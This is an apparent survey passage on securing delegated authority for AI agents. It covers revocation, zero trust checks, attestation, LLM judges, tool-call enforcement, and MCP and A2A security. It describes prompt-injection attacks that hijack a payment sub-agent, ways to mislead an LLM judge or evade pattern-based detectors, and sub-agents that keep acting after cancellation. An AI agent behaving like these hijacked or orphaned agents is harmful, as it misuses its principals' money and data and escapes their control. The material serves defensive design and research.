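Other companies can now use the same method through two standards that the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved as final. The Shared Signals Framework delivers security events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines what some of those events mean. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes "human or robotic users" in its scope. Its "session revoked" event can identify a single session, or a user, device or organisation whose sessions should all end. The event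 can also give a reason and record whether an administrator, a user, a policy or the system triggered it. It has no defined field for grants that an agent has made to others, so the receiver would need its own record of those.

The issuer may also want to act before it is sure something is wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has been given from the part it may currently use. A warning about one agent could then trigger restrictions on the agents below it in the chain while their credentials remain valid. If the alarm proves false, the company can lift the restrictions without reissuing credentials.

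### What happened with web certificates

People have been revoking signed credentials on a large scale for far longer on the web than anywhere else. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and its owner asks the issuer to revoke the certificate if someone steals the private key. Browsers can then download the issuer's list of revoked certificates or check a particular one with the issuer's server.

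*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Yabing Liu et al., 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The desktop browsers often failed to check for revocation, and the mobile ones never checked. Chrome came with its own list of revoked certificates, which contained 0.35% of all revocations. Checking took time and used bandwidth, and a browser that refused to open a page whenever an issuer's server was down would have annoyed its users.

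Since then the industry has relied more on expiry. In 2025 browser makers and certificate issuers voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

The comparison with agents is imperfect. A browser maker bears the burden of a check that mostly protects other people, whereas a company's own payment service runs the check to protect the company's money. The incentives look more like the web's when an agent calls another firm's service, because that firm bears the burden of each check and may lose nothing if it skips one.

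### Cancelling everything below a grant

By 14:05 the paying sub-agent has given the transfer sub-agent a token of its own, and the company needs to cancel that one as well. This is easy when an agent has to present its whole chain of tokens, as in Niyikiza's format. The payment service puts the paying sub-agent's token on its list and refuses any chain that contains it, even if the company never knew the transfer sub-agent existed.

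OAuth's exchange method issues a new, independent token. Zagidulin and Caballero note that, under the specification, revoking one token in a chain does not cancel the others. In dSD-JWT, another proposal they examined, an issuer can revoke only the first credential, and every later grant remains valid until it expires.

Some systems cancel agents instead of tokens, and this goes wrong when agents share a helper. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) identifies two opposite errors, cancelling too much and cancelling too little. Suppose the transfer sub-agent also works for a payroll agent, which has given it a separate grant. If the system shuts down the paying sub-agent's helpers and everything beneath them, payroll stops too. If the transfer sub-agent has passed work to an agent at the bank, and the company's system can see only its own agents, the bank's agent keeps its authority.

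*VERA* treats the grants as a graph G, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has authorised. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point by following arrows. Removing a set R of grants should cancel exactly

reach(G) \ reach(G \ R),

meaning the agents that had a path before and have none now. The transfer sub-agent survives the loss of one grant because the path through payroll remains.

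The system has to work this out for all the cancelled grants together. If the company withdraws both of the transfer sub-agent's grants and the system examines them one at a time, it finds each time that the other grant is still there, and cancels nothing. Under the formula, one surviving path is also enough for an agent to keep its authority, so a company that requires two approvals for an agent would need a different rule.

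The researchers replayed 25 test cases built with LangGraph, a popular agent framework. In 13 of them some agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8 the sharing crossed between organisations. The cases show that ordinary agent software produces this situation, but not how common it is in business. Redell raised the same issue in 1974, using the example of a program that receives capabilities for one object from two other programs, and concluded that revoking one capability should leave the other in place.

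If the shared transfer sub-agent keeps running because payroll's grant is still active, it might complete a payment it had half prepared under the cancelled grant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires each piece of unfinished work to be tied to a particular grant. If that grant is cancelled, the work may continue only if another current grant is sufficient by itself to authorize it.

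### Workers that outlive their task

Cancelling a task does not always stop the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after their supervisor agent is terminated, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. However, such a signal is usually only a request. In both of the main agent protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), the receiver attempts the cancellation but may not complete it. Zhu and Wang cite an experiment on agent frameworks that found orphans, which kept working after the cancellation, and zombies, which acted after their task had timed out.

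In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent reserves something with an outside provider and queues a message to complete the transaction. The company then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. The reports of all three events are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker elsewhere picks it up and completes the transaction.

| What the company sees | What may still act |
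|---|---|
| The agent acknowledges the cancellation | its sub-agents, and messages already sent |
| The agent's process exits | remote tasks, timers and queued jobs |
| The issuer revokes the token | credentials derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |

Their remedy puts the final check at the point where an action takes effect:

1. The company marks the grant as retired, so that nobody can issue new authority under it.
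2. Each service installs a fence, which refuses to complete any action that depends on the retired grant, however long ago the agent requested it.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence went up, and which messages it has passed to other services.
4. A coordinator matches the messages sent with those received, since a message in transit would appear in neither service's list of open work.

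The coordinator declares the grant finished only if the reports are complete and agree. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never changes it to success. In the paper's small tests, cancellation alone failed to stop a scheduled action, but the fences blocked it.

The method requires every service that an agent might use to install fences and keep such records. If a service reveals nothing about its unfinished work, the result remains indeterminate permanently. An invoice company could meet these requirements for its own payment service and perhaps its bank. For other services, it would have to limit in advance what its agents can schedule.

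### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation changes what an agent can do next. Redell wrote that it could not be expected to undo any use of a capability before it was revoked, and Zhu and Wang likewise exclude reversing completed actions from their method's guarantees. If the paying sub-agent has already paid the caterer €1,200, the company has to ask the bank or the caterer to return the money.

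Information is harder to recover than money. The reading sub-agent may have sent the invoices to an outsider, and closing the folder doesn't delete the outsider's copy. A hijacked agent may also have used its access to gain further access. If it found a password in a document or registered a new key with a supplier's website, cascading revocation won't cancel that credential because it doesn't derive from the company's grant. The company has to find each such credential and cancel it with whoever issued it.

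Text from a revoked agent also remains in other agents' memory. Suppose the paying sub-agent told the orchestrator that the money owed to the printer is now owed to the caterer, and the orchestrator saved this in its long-term notes. The company revokes all the sub-agent's tokens and shuts it down. A month later the orchestrator reads its notes, creates a new paying sub-agent with a valid token, and instructs it to pay the caterer. To prevent this, someone has to delete the note, which they can find only if the orchestrator recorded which agent it came from.

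## What does continuous verification check, and what can it not see?

A company can revoke a grant only after somebody notices that something is wrong. In the invoice example, the clerk noticed at 14:05. Zero trust systems examine requests before they reach a resource, using current information about who is asking and how, without waiting for a person to notice a problem.

### The path of one request

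Google built an influential early system of this kind, called BeyondCorp. Google stopped relying on a privileged internal network and moved its corporate applications to the internet (Ward and Beyer, 2014, *BeyondCorp*). An employee in the office now goes through the same checks as one in a café.

The checkpoint is a proxy, a server that relays requests to the applications behind it. Suppose an employee opens a billing application on a laptop. As Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, describe the design, the request takes this path:

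1. The laptop presents a certificate and proves to the proxy that it holds the matching private key.
2. The proxy confirms the employee's identity with Google's login service.
3. The proxy asks a central Access Control Engine whether this person may reach this application from this device.
4. If the answer is yes, the proxy removes the employee's credential, so that the application can't reuse it, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
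5. The application applies its own finer rules, such as whether this employee may change this record.

The engine's decision depends heavily on the device. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains that Google sorts devices into trust tiers using dozens of facts, including whether the disk is encrypted and the security updates are recent. Each application requires a minimum tier. A laptop that lacks a critical update may reach only the services that repair it. The system reconsiders a device's tier when the device changes state or stops reporting, and changes usually reach the proxies in less than a second.

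NIST described the same arrangement in general terms in 2020. In its terms, the proxy is a policy enforcement point and the engine is a policy decision point. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection. Every route to a resource should pass through an enforcement point, and the decision components should communicate on a network that requesters can't reach.

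NIST's architecture grants access for a session and allows the system to have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". This suits a person who signs in to read email. An agent that makes two calls a second makes 600 in a five-minute session, and a document it reads halfway through can change what it does in the remaining 300. Designers of agent systems therefore want a check on every call.

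### Which program is asking?

An agent can't be identified by a face or fingerprint, so the first check is which program sent the call. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each running program a name that other programs can verify. In its reference implementation, SPIRE, a helper program on the same machine gets details about the caller from the operating system, such as the account it runs under or the container it came from. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered, the helper issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the caller's SPIFFE name. The caller therefore doesn't need a stored password, which an attacker could steal.

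A SPIFFE identity is only as specific as its registration entry. If the invoice company runs its orchestrator and both sub-agents in one process, they share one identity, and the payment service can't use it to distinguish the reading sub-agent's calls from the paying sub-agent's.

The next check is whether the caller holds the right key. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally makes only the server prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. Someone who has copied the certificate but not the key can't connect. Cittadini and colleagues note that secure hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key.

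Mutual TLS proves who is at the other end of a connection. When a proxy sits in between, the payment service sees the proxy's key and has to rely on the proxy to identify the sender. With DPoP, an OAuth standard from 2023, the client instead attaches a short message signed with its own key to each request, and the service checks that the key matches the one named in the token.

However, Silverlock points out that this proof covers only the request's HTTP method and web address, not the body, where a payment service would normally expect the payee and amount. A proof made for a €1,200 payment to the printer would also match a €5,000 payment to the caterer sent to the same web address. TLS protects the body in transit between two machines, but a faulty or compromised component between the policy check and the connection could still change it. Silverlock's remedy is to freeze the complete request,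 then authorise and send that same copy. Niyikiza's token format closes the gap by having the agent sign the arguments too.

Attestation provides evidence about the software an agent runs on. Usually, a security chip records a hash of each component as the computer loads it, then signs the record. A remote verifier compares the hashes with those of approved versions. This can reveal that someone has replaced the agent's program or model, but not that a prompt injection has hijacked the agent, because the injected text arrives as ordinary input and changes neither.

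### Attesting behaviour instead of software

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting evidence about what an agent does on the shared computing clusters that scientists use for large calculations. An agent there usually inherits all its user's access, and the cluster permits its encrypted connection to its language model. If the user works on three projects, a hijacked agent can read the data of all three and send it out through that connection.

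Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

1. Each agent receives a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and limits such as how much data it may send. A person can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task.
2. Software in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, starts a program or uses the network.
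3. Once a second, a signed summary goes to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for files that one agent writes and another reads soon afterwards.
4. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, cuts its access to files, suspends its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues ran each of four attacks three times on a real machine, and AEGIS detected every one.

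| Attack | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 50 bytes |
| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| One agent leaves data in a shared place for another to send out | 503 bytes |

Detection took half a second because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. The byte counts are low mainly because the test attacks sent very little. At 100 megabits a second, an agent could send about 6 megabytes in that half second. The paper acknowledges that AEGIS contains an attack without preventing its first step, which makes it a poor fit for payments.

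In a separate set of simulated runs, three conventional defences each caught two of the four attacks, and a tool that analysed each agent's behaviour in isolation caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but when Li and colleagues switched off any one of its four specialised checks, it missed exactly one attack. Because the checks match the attacks so closely, the result is little evidence that AEGIS would catch an attack they weren't designed for. One of the checks uses a list of known injection patterns. It is off by default, and an attacker could evade it with new wording.

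AEGIS also raised no alarms in six harmless workflows, including one in which two agents shared files with permission. The workflows contained only 42 actions in total, so a system that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions would still have about a 66% chance (0.99⁴²) of raising no alarms.

### What the task has already touched

Whether an action is safe can depend on what came before it. Sending a message to a supplier's support desk is harmless until the agent has read confidential accounts. Silverlock's Agent Access Model makes this history part of every decision.

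When a task starts, an Access Engine uses the templates described earlier to set the maximum permissions for the task's agents. An Identity Broker then issues a credential that expires no later than the task ends. The harness, the program that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls, holds the credential's key and never exposes it to the model. The harness checks each tool call against the task's limits, and a separate network control checks outgoing connections. If an attacker exploits a bug in the harness, the network control should still block connections to unapproved addresses.

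A component called the Trust Ratchet then removes capabilities as the task goes on. Its main purpose is to prevent data leaks:

1. An agent requests data that the company's policy marks as protected.
2. The harness receives the data but doesn't yet show it to the model.
3. The system records a new, more restricted state. Every enforcement point discards its old decisions, stops or rechecks work in progress, and confirms the change.
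4. After the last confirmation, the harness releases the data. If any confirmation is missing, the data stays blocked.

If the harness released the data before the third step, a sub-agent working in parallel could send it out through a connection that was still open. The restrictions apply to the whole task, and nobody, including the person who started it, can lift them while it runs. Work that needs a lost capability requires a new task with fresh authorisation. Protected data carried into that task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step declassifies it.

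In Silverlock's ledger example, described earlier, the protected data is a settlement report from a payment processor. Before the model reads the report, the system closes the agent's routes to the processor and the support desk, so the agent can only read two ledgers and post a summary. If the agent follows the attacker's instruction to contact support, the harness blocks the attempt. The summary has a fixed form with a status and some totals, because an agent could copy account details into a free-text field.

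Silverlock lists what could still go wrong. An attacker may have compromised the approved destination, the summary's format may let too much through, or the data may leave by a route that no control covers. Coarse labels would also make the ratchet block harmless work.

The ratchet would help the invoice company less than it helps the ledger team. The company's agents have to make payments after reading strangers' invoices, so the company can't take away an agent's power to pay once it has read one. It could take away the power to add payees or change bank details. That would stop the forged request for payment to a new account, but not the caterer's false claim to the printer's €1,200.

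Silverlock considers the problem unsolved for agents that serve several people. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and their shared agent summarises a discussion that draws on those figures. If Bob asks about the discussion, a full answer leaks the figures. If the agent uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. The agent can also leak the figures by giving Bob a saved answer it prepared for Alice.

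### A reasoning system behind each decision

Google's successor to BeyondCorp relies more on judgement. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) argues that trusting a whole application is too coarse when agents read far more data than people do. Its design decides whether to allow each action on each resource. Fixed rules set the minimum restrictions, called the "floor", and an AI reasoning engine can add more.

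Most of the reasoning happens before a request arrives, because a language model is too slow to decide while the user waits. AI systems read personnel records, project assignments and documents, and turn them into labels, such as "works on customers A, B and C" or "highly confidential". When a request arrives, a fast check applies rules to these labels. A slower analysis looks at patterns over time, such as a person opening 500% more files than their colleagues.

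The engine can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge. A challenge might require the user to touch a security key, explain the request or get a manager's approval. If the evidence gets worse, the system can impose a containment, which removes some or all of the user's access until the user passes a challenge or the security team lifts it.

In Valente and Zalewski's example, an agent called SalesGenie is authorised to read sales reports. A user who works on financial services accounts prompts it, and it tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp would allow this, because the user, the agent and the machine are all genuine and authorised. Beyond Zero has a policy that requires a relevant work assignment for documents of that kind, and the user has none. The user must confirm that the agent's request was intended, then get approval from the team that owns the document.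 When the user fails these challenges and a fuller analysis finds signs of data theft, the system contains the user.

An ordinary rule triggers the first intervention in this story, but AI supplied the labels the rule uses, so a wrong label could lead to a wrong decision even if the rule worked as written. Google has published no measurements of how often that happens. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) says that early internal deployments have improved detection of access abuse, but gives no figures.

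### The right agent with the wrong purpose

These checks miss the caterer's false claim because the paying sub-agent is the registered program, holds the right key and runs approved software, and the payment is within its limits. NIST acknowledges the same limit for people, noting that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to access.

Fixed rules can catch the caterer only if somebody thought to write the relevant one, such as the check against approved orders suggested earlier. But the company can test these rules in advance, and nothing written in an invoice can change them.

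Trust scores try to cover cases that the rules leave out. NIST distinguishes systems that require a request to meet every criterion from those that add up weighted evidence and grant access above a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

Each x is a piece of evidence, each w is its weight and θ is the threshold. The sum lets strong evidence of one kind make up for weak evidence of another. Suppose a valid key is worth 0.4, approved software 0.3 and normal behaviour 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. An agent with the right key and software gets access even when it behaves very strangely, but a system that requires all three would refuse it.

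NIST still sees advantages in scores that account for recent history, because they adapt faster than rules that administrators have to rewrite. If a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100, a system that uses these scores can raise an alert.

History is a weaker guide for agents. A new sub-agent has none, and an agent's workload may vary a lot from one task to the next. A single document can also hijack an agent that has behaved well for months, and the agent's score will still reflect those months. The payment to the caterer would look normal anyway, because the company pays the caterer regularly.

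A language model acting as a judge could do better, since it can assess whether an action makes sense for the task. It might notice that the company hasn't ordered any food. But Silverlock argues, without test results, that an attacker can use the same text to mislead an agent and to shape a system's estimate of that agent's intent. This applies directly to Valente and Zalewski's proposal to use agents' prompts and plans as evidence of intent. If the caterer's claim has convinced the paying sub-agent, the sub-agent's plan will give the transferred debt as the reason for the payment.

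The company can limit what the judge reads. A judge that sees only the clerk's request and the proposed payment is harder to manipulate, but it can't check whether the debt exists. If it also reads the caterer's document, it can examine the claim but may wrongly accept it. The best evidence is a record that the caterer can't write to, such as the company's list of orders, and ordinary software may be able to compare the payment with that record without a judge. Using the same model as agent and judge adds risk, because wording that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other.

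The harm from a misled judge also depends on what the judge is allowed to do. If it can only block or challenge actions that the rules already allow, an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what the rules permit. The attacker gains more if the judge can grant new access or waive a check. Beyond Zero mostly uses its reasoning engine to add restrictions, but Valente and Zalewski expect future versions to skip some challenges when the risk looks low, which would let an attacker avoid them by looking ordinary.

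### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even a judge that nobody manages to fool can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

The chance that any particular alarm is genuine is therefore

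9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in 1,100. If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, the company needs about 834 hours of review a day, which is more than 100 full-time staff. They would probably also become careless. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the reviewers would stop about one of the nine harmful actions.

The company could block flagged actions automatically, but its agents would often fail at harmless tasks. If false alarms are independent and affect 1% of harmless actions, a harmless task of 100 actions has a 37% chance of finishing without a wrongful block (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

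Catching more attacks hardly helps, because even a perfect detector would add only one true alarm. The false-alarm rate makes the difference.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

To show that a detector belongs in the last row, its developers would have to test it on hundreds of thousands of harmless actions.

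A second detector could review the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Two language models that read the same text are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Because the detector misses 10% of attacks, an attacker who tries seven different wordings has about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). This assumes that the detector judges each attempt independently and that the company doesn't stop the agent after the first alarm.

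Another option is to limit what an agent can do "so there is less to judge in the first place", which Silverlock presents as the purpose of the Agent Access Model. Suppose fixed limits allow only 10,000 of the million daily actions to move money or send data outside the company, and all 10 harmful actions are among those 10,000. If the original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, judges only these, it raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which one or two people could review in a day.

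## What do current agent frameworks and standards enforce?

As of late 2026, the popular agent frameworks leave developers to build most limits like these themselves. The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other do more, but they mainly protect the link between two parties, even though authority often passes through three or four.

### Seeing a tool and having permission to use it

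A framework gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that specifies its arguments and their types. Suppose the invoice company gives a tool called pay(account, amount) to the paying sub-agent but not to the reading sub-agent. The reading sub-agent then can't make payments, but the paying sub-agent can pay any account, including the forger's, because the schema requires only that the account be text and the amount a number.

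Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, uses "capability gating" to mean controlling which tools an agent is offered. A capability here is only an entry in the list of tools and, unlike an object capability, doesn't tie the right to pay to a particular payee. Per-call authorisation goes further and decides whether to allow a specific call, given its values and the user it is for.

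Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits at fixed versions: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe. By default, none of the three uses ordinary code to check the argument values in a model's call against a policy before the call runs, and to refuse the call if the check fails.

| Toolkit | Default checks | Left to the developer |
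|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | the tool is on the menu, and usually the arguments have the right form | rules on values, approval by a person |
| LlamaIndex | the tool is on the menu | rules on values, approval by a person |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | the action is on a fixed list, and the company's Stripe key covers it | rules on amounts, customers and web addresses |

When a model requests a tool that isn't in its list of available tools, LlamaIndex returns a message that the tool wasn't found but raises no security alert. A hijacked agent can therefore keep guessing tool names unnoticed unless the developer has added monitoring.

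To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built LangChain tools for a mock payment system and gave the framework a fixed call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call. The audit describes this as a design choice that developers need to know about, not a flaw in the code. It did not cover Stripe's own remote service, which may perform more checks.

### ScopeGate

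Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an enforcement point between the model and its tools. It works through five rules in order:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Every argument that the policy restricts must have an allowed value.
3. A payment must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy demands one, the call must come with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request.
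5. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

No language model may write or draft the policy, even in advance. This excludes designs like Conseca and Progent, in which a model writes the policy. Injected text therefore cannot shape the policy, but the company has to write every rule itself.

In tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a collection of attempted bypasses. Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model attack it 40 times and told the model why each attempt failed. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. It allowed all 10 harmless calls. These samples are small, so even if the attempts were independent, zero bypasses in 29 calls would still fit a true bypass rate of up to about 10%, and zero wrongful refusals in 10 would fit a rate of up to about 26%.

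The bypass tests exposed a bug in an early version, which accepted a payment of "NaN" ("not a number"), the value programs use for the result of an impossible calculation. That version checked whether the amount was more than the ceiling, but every comparison with NaN is false, so the payment passed. The current version checks that the amount is within the allowed range, so it rejects NaN.

ScopeGate would stop the payment to the forger's account but not the one to the caterer, because its published algorithm keeps no running total. It also checks only the arguments that the policy restricts, so if an update added an argument to the pay tool, ScopeGate would accept any value for it until somebody wrote a rule. Niyikiza's token format would refuse a call with an argument that no rule covers.

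The missing checks matter more for cheaper models. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. A company that runs its sub-agents on cheaper models therefore relies more on the enforcement point.

### Eight requirements and nine standards

A check on each call doesn't show whether the agent making it received its authority properly. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined this question in *Delegation Without Trust*. Both work at VotalAI, which sells an authorisation product for agents. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output, and ask whether the agent can then exceed the authority it was given. They derive eight requirements from this and rate nine existing standards against each.

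| Requirement | Standards rated as fully meeting it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | macaroons, Biscuit |
| A credential works only for the program that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials are short-lived | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
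| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
| Revocation reaches enforcement points promptly | none |
| A tamper-evident record links every action to its delegation chain | none |
| Something outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements, and together they fully meet only six. Dantuluri and Sundi also found no standard that explains how to combine the nine so that each hand-over produces a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent.

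They then checked the defaults of four systems by running LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements. MCP met one fully and several in part, but had no mechanism for narrowing authority at each step. The LangGraph finding agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's, from a separate audit that used a different method.

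The individual ratings are less reliable than the overall finding. They rest on the authors' reading of each specification, and two of the paper's tables rate MCP differently. One gives it partial credit for changing keys and for revocation but none for record-keeping. The other gives it partial credit for record-keeping but none for changing keys or revocation.

### A broker that left 1.5 actions out of 8,100

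Dantuluri and Sundi also wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that every delegation and tool call must pass through. When an agent delegates work, the broker issues a new token that covers only the smaller task, expires soon and works only for the receiving program. When an agent calls a tool, the broker checks the token without using a model.

A simulation ran 2,000 delegations in an invented environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A hijacked sub-agent had access to all 8,100 actions with one shared credential, but to an average of 1.5 with the broker.

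This result follows largely from the design. The broker permits exactly the actions in the token, so 1.5 is the average number of actions per task in the simulation. The shared credential was the worst possible comparison because it covered every action. The simulation does illustrate that the number of actions a sub-agent can take stays the same as the company adds tools, provided its task stays the same size. The simulation didn't use a language model, so it can't show how often an agent would misuse the one or two actions it keeps.

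VotalAI's broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers expected, an attacker who could pass as the victim's program could still use that program's stolen token. Tying tokens to programs therefore doesn't protect agents from each other when they share one process and one identity. VotalAI has not released the broker, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

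### The Model Context Protocol

MCP is the most common way to connect agents to tools. Its software development kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A company that offers a tool runs an MCP server, and the agent's program connects to it as a client.

The current Model Context Protocol rules, *Authorization* (2026), make authorisation optional. Many servers run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client. The rules tell these servers to take their credentials from the environment instead of following the authorisation procedure. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server runs with all the client's privileges unless someone confines it. This is another case of ambient authority, since the server gets those privileges from where it runs.

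For servers on the web that do use authorisation, the procedure is stricter:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses and points the client to its authorisation server, usually naming the scopes (permissions) that the request needs.
2. The client asks for a token and states which MCP server it is for. The user approves.
3. The client attaches the token to every request.
4. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and was issued for that server.
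5. If a later request needs more, the server names the missing scopes, and the client can ask for a new token.

The fourth step prevents a dishonest server from taking a token it receives and using it at another server. But these are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can still use it at the server it was meant for. Zagidulin and Caballero consider bearer tokens dangerous at any layer of an agent system.

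The fifth step makes authority grow. The client is supposed to ask for everything it had before plus whatever it now lacks:

S(new) = S(previous) ∪ S(missing).

An agent that starts with read permission and needs to write one file ends up with a token for both reading and writing. The rules include no step for removing the write permission afterward. Scopes also describe kinds of operation, such as writing files. A server may consider a call's arguments when deciding which scopes to require, but it doesn't have to.

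Companies often run weaker protections than the rules describe. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered their tools without authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The survey predates the July 2026 rules, but those are unlikely to have improved security much by themselves, because the six changes to authorisation that Tabata (2026) counts in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* all clarify existing OAuth practice.

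### When an MCP server calls another service

Suppose the invoice company's payment tool is an MCP server that calls the bank. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token. The server must use a separate token issued by the bank's authorisation server. If servers forwarded tokens, agents could use them directly with the bank and bypass the payment tool's limits, and the bank's records could show the wrong caller.

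The rules do not require the bank's token to be narrower than the agent's, or to record which agent or user the payment is for. The payment server could use one token with full control of the company's account for every request. Like Hardy's compiler, it could then be led to use its own authority for a caller that lacks it.

Developers had trouble getting the separate token. The blogger peteski22 (2025), in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, complained that the June 2025 rules banned forwarding without offering a standard alternative, so even official implementations couldn't comply. The current text allows the server to act as an OAuth client of the other service, but leaves most of the design to the developer.

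MCP's security guidance also describes a confused deputy attack that exploits a user's earlier consent. An MCP server that connects many clients to another service may register with that service under a single client ID. Once a user approves the connection, the service stores a cookie in their browser and stops asking for approval. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the cookie makes the service skip the approval page and issue a code. The link redirects the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. To prevent this, the MCP server has to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved.

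### The Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) governs requests from one agent to another. An agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills and how callers must authenticate. The caller then sends that agent a task, and both track the task until it ends.

Version 1.0 of A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains. A caller that lists tasks sees only those it is authorised to see. The agent must also check a caller's access before looking up a task, so that its answer doesn't reveal whether the task exists. A supplier's agent that works with the invoice company's orchestrator therefore can't use A2A to read or cancel another supplier's tasks.

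These checks control access to tasks, but not what the receiving agent does with its own tools. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* requires that agent to enforce authorisation before it takes sensitive actions on the systems behind it, and suggests separate permissions for each skill. This works only if code outside the model enforces the authorisation.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to collaborate without revealing their plans or tools, which makes further delegation hard to see from outside. Suppose the orchestrator asks the bank's agent to make a payment abroad, and the bank's agent passes the currency exchange to a third agent. The company can follow the status of its own task but may not know that the third agent exists. Each agent can authenticate its immediate caller, and both requests can pass A2A's checks, without anyone comparing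 the third agent's authority with what the company originally granted.

The immediate caller may also differ from the person who wants the work done. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* gives the example of a coordinating service that calls an agent on a user's behalf. If the receiving agent checks only the coordinator's identity, it treats every user alike.

An agent can sign its card, but signatures are optional. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion", since an impostor could have written it. A signature proves who published the card, but a dishonest agent can sign a false description of its skills.

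### Work at the standards bodies

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete proposal for joining the existing pieces. Its authors, who work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Okta and three other companies, submitted the July 2026 draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as individuals. The draft is informational, defines no new protocol and expires on 7 January 2027.

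The draft treats an agent like any other program that needs an identity. The identity comes from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group that generalises SPIFFE's names. WIMSE ties each name to a key. In one of its methods, the agent signs both the request's address and a digest of the request's body, which closes the gap Silverlock found in DPoP.

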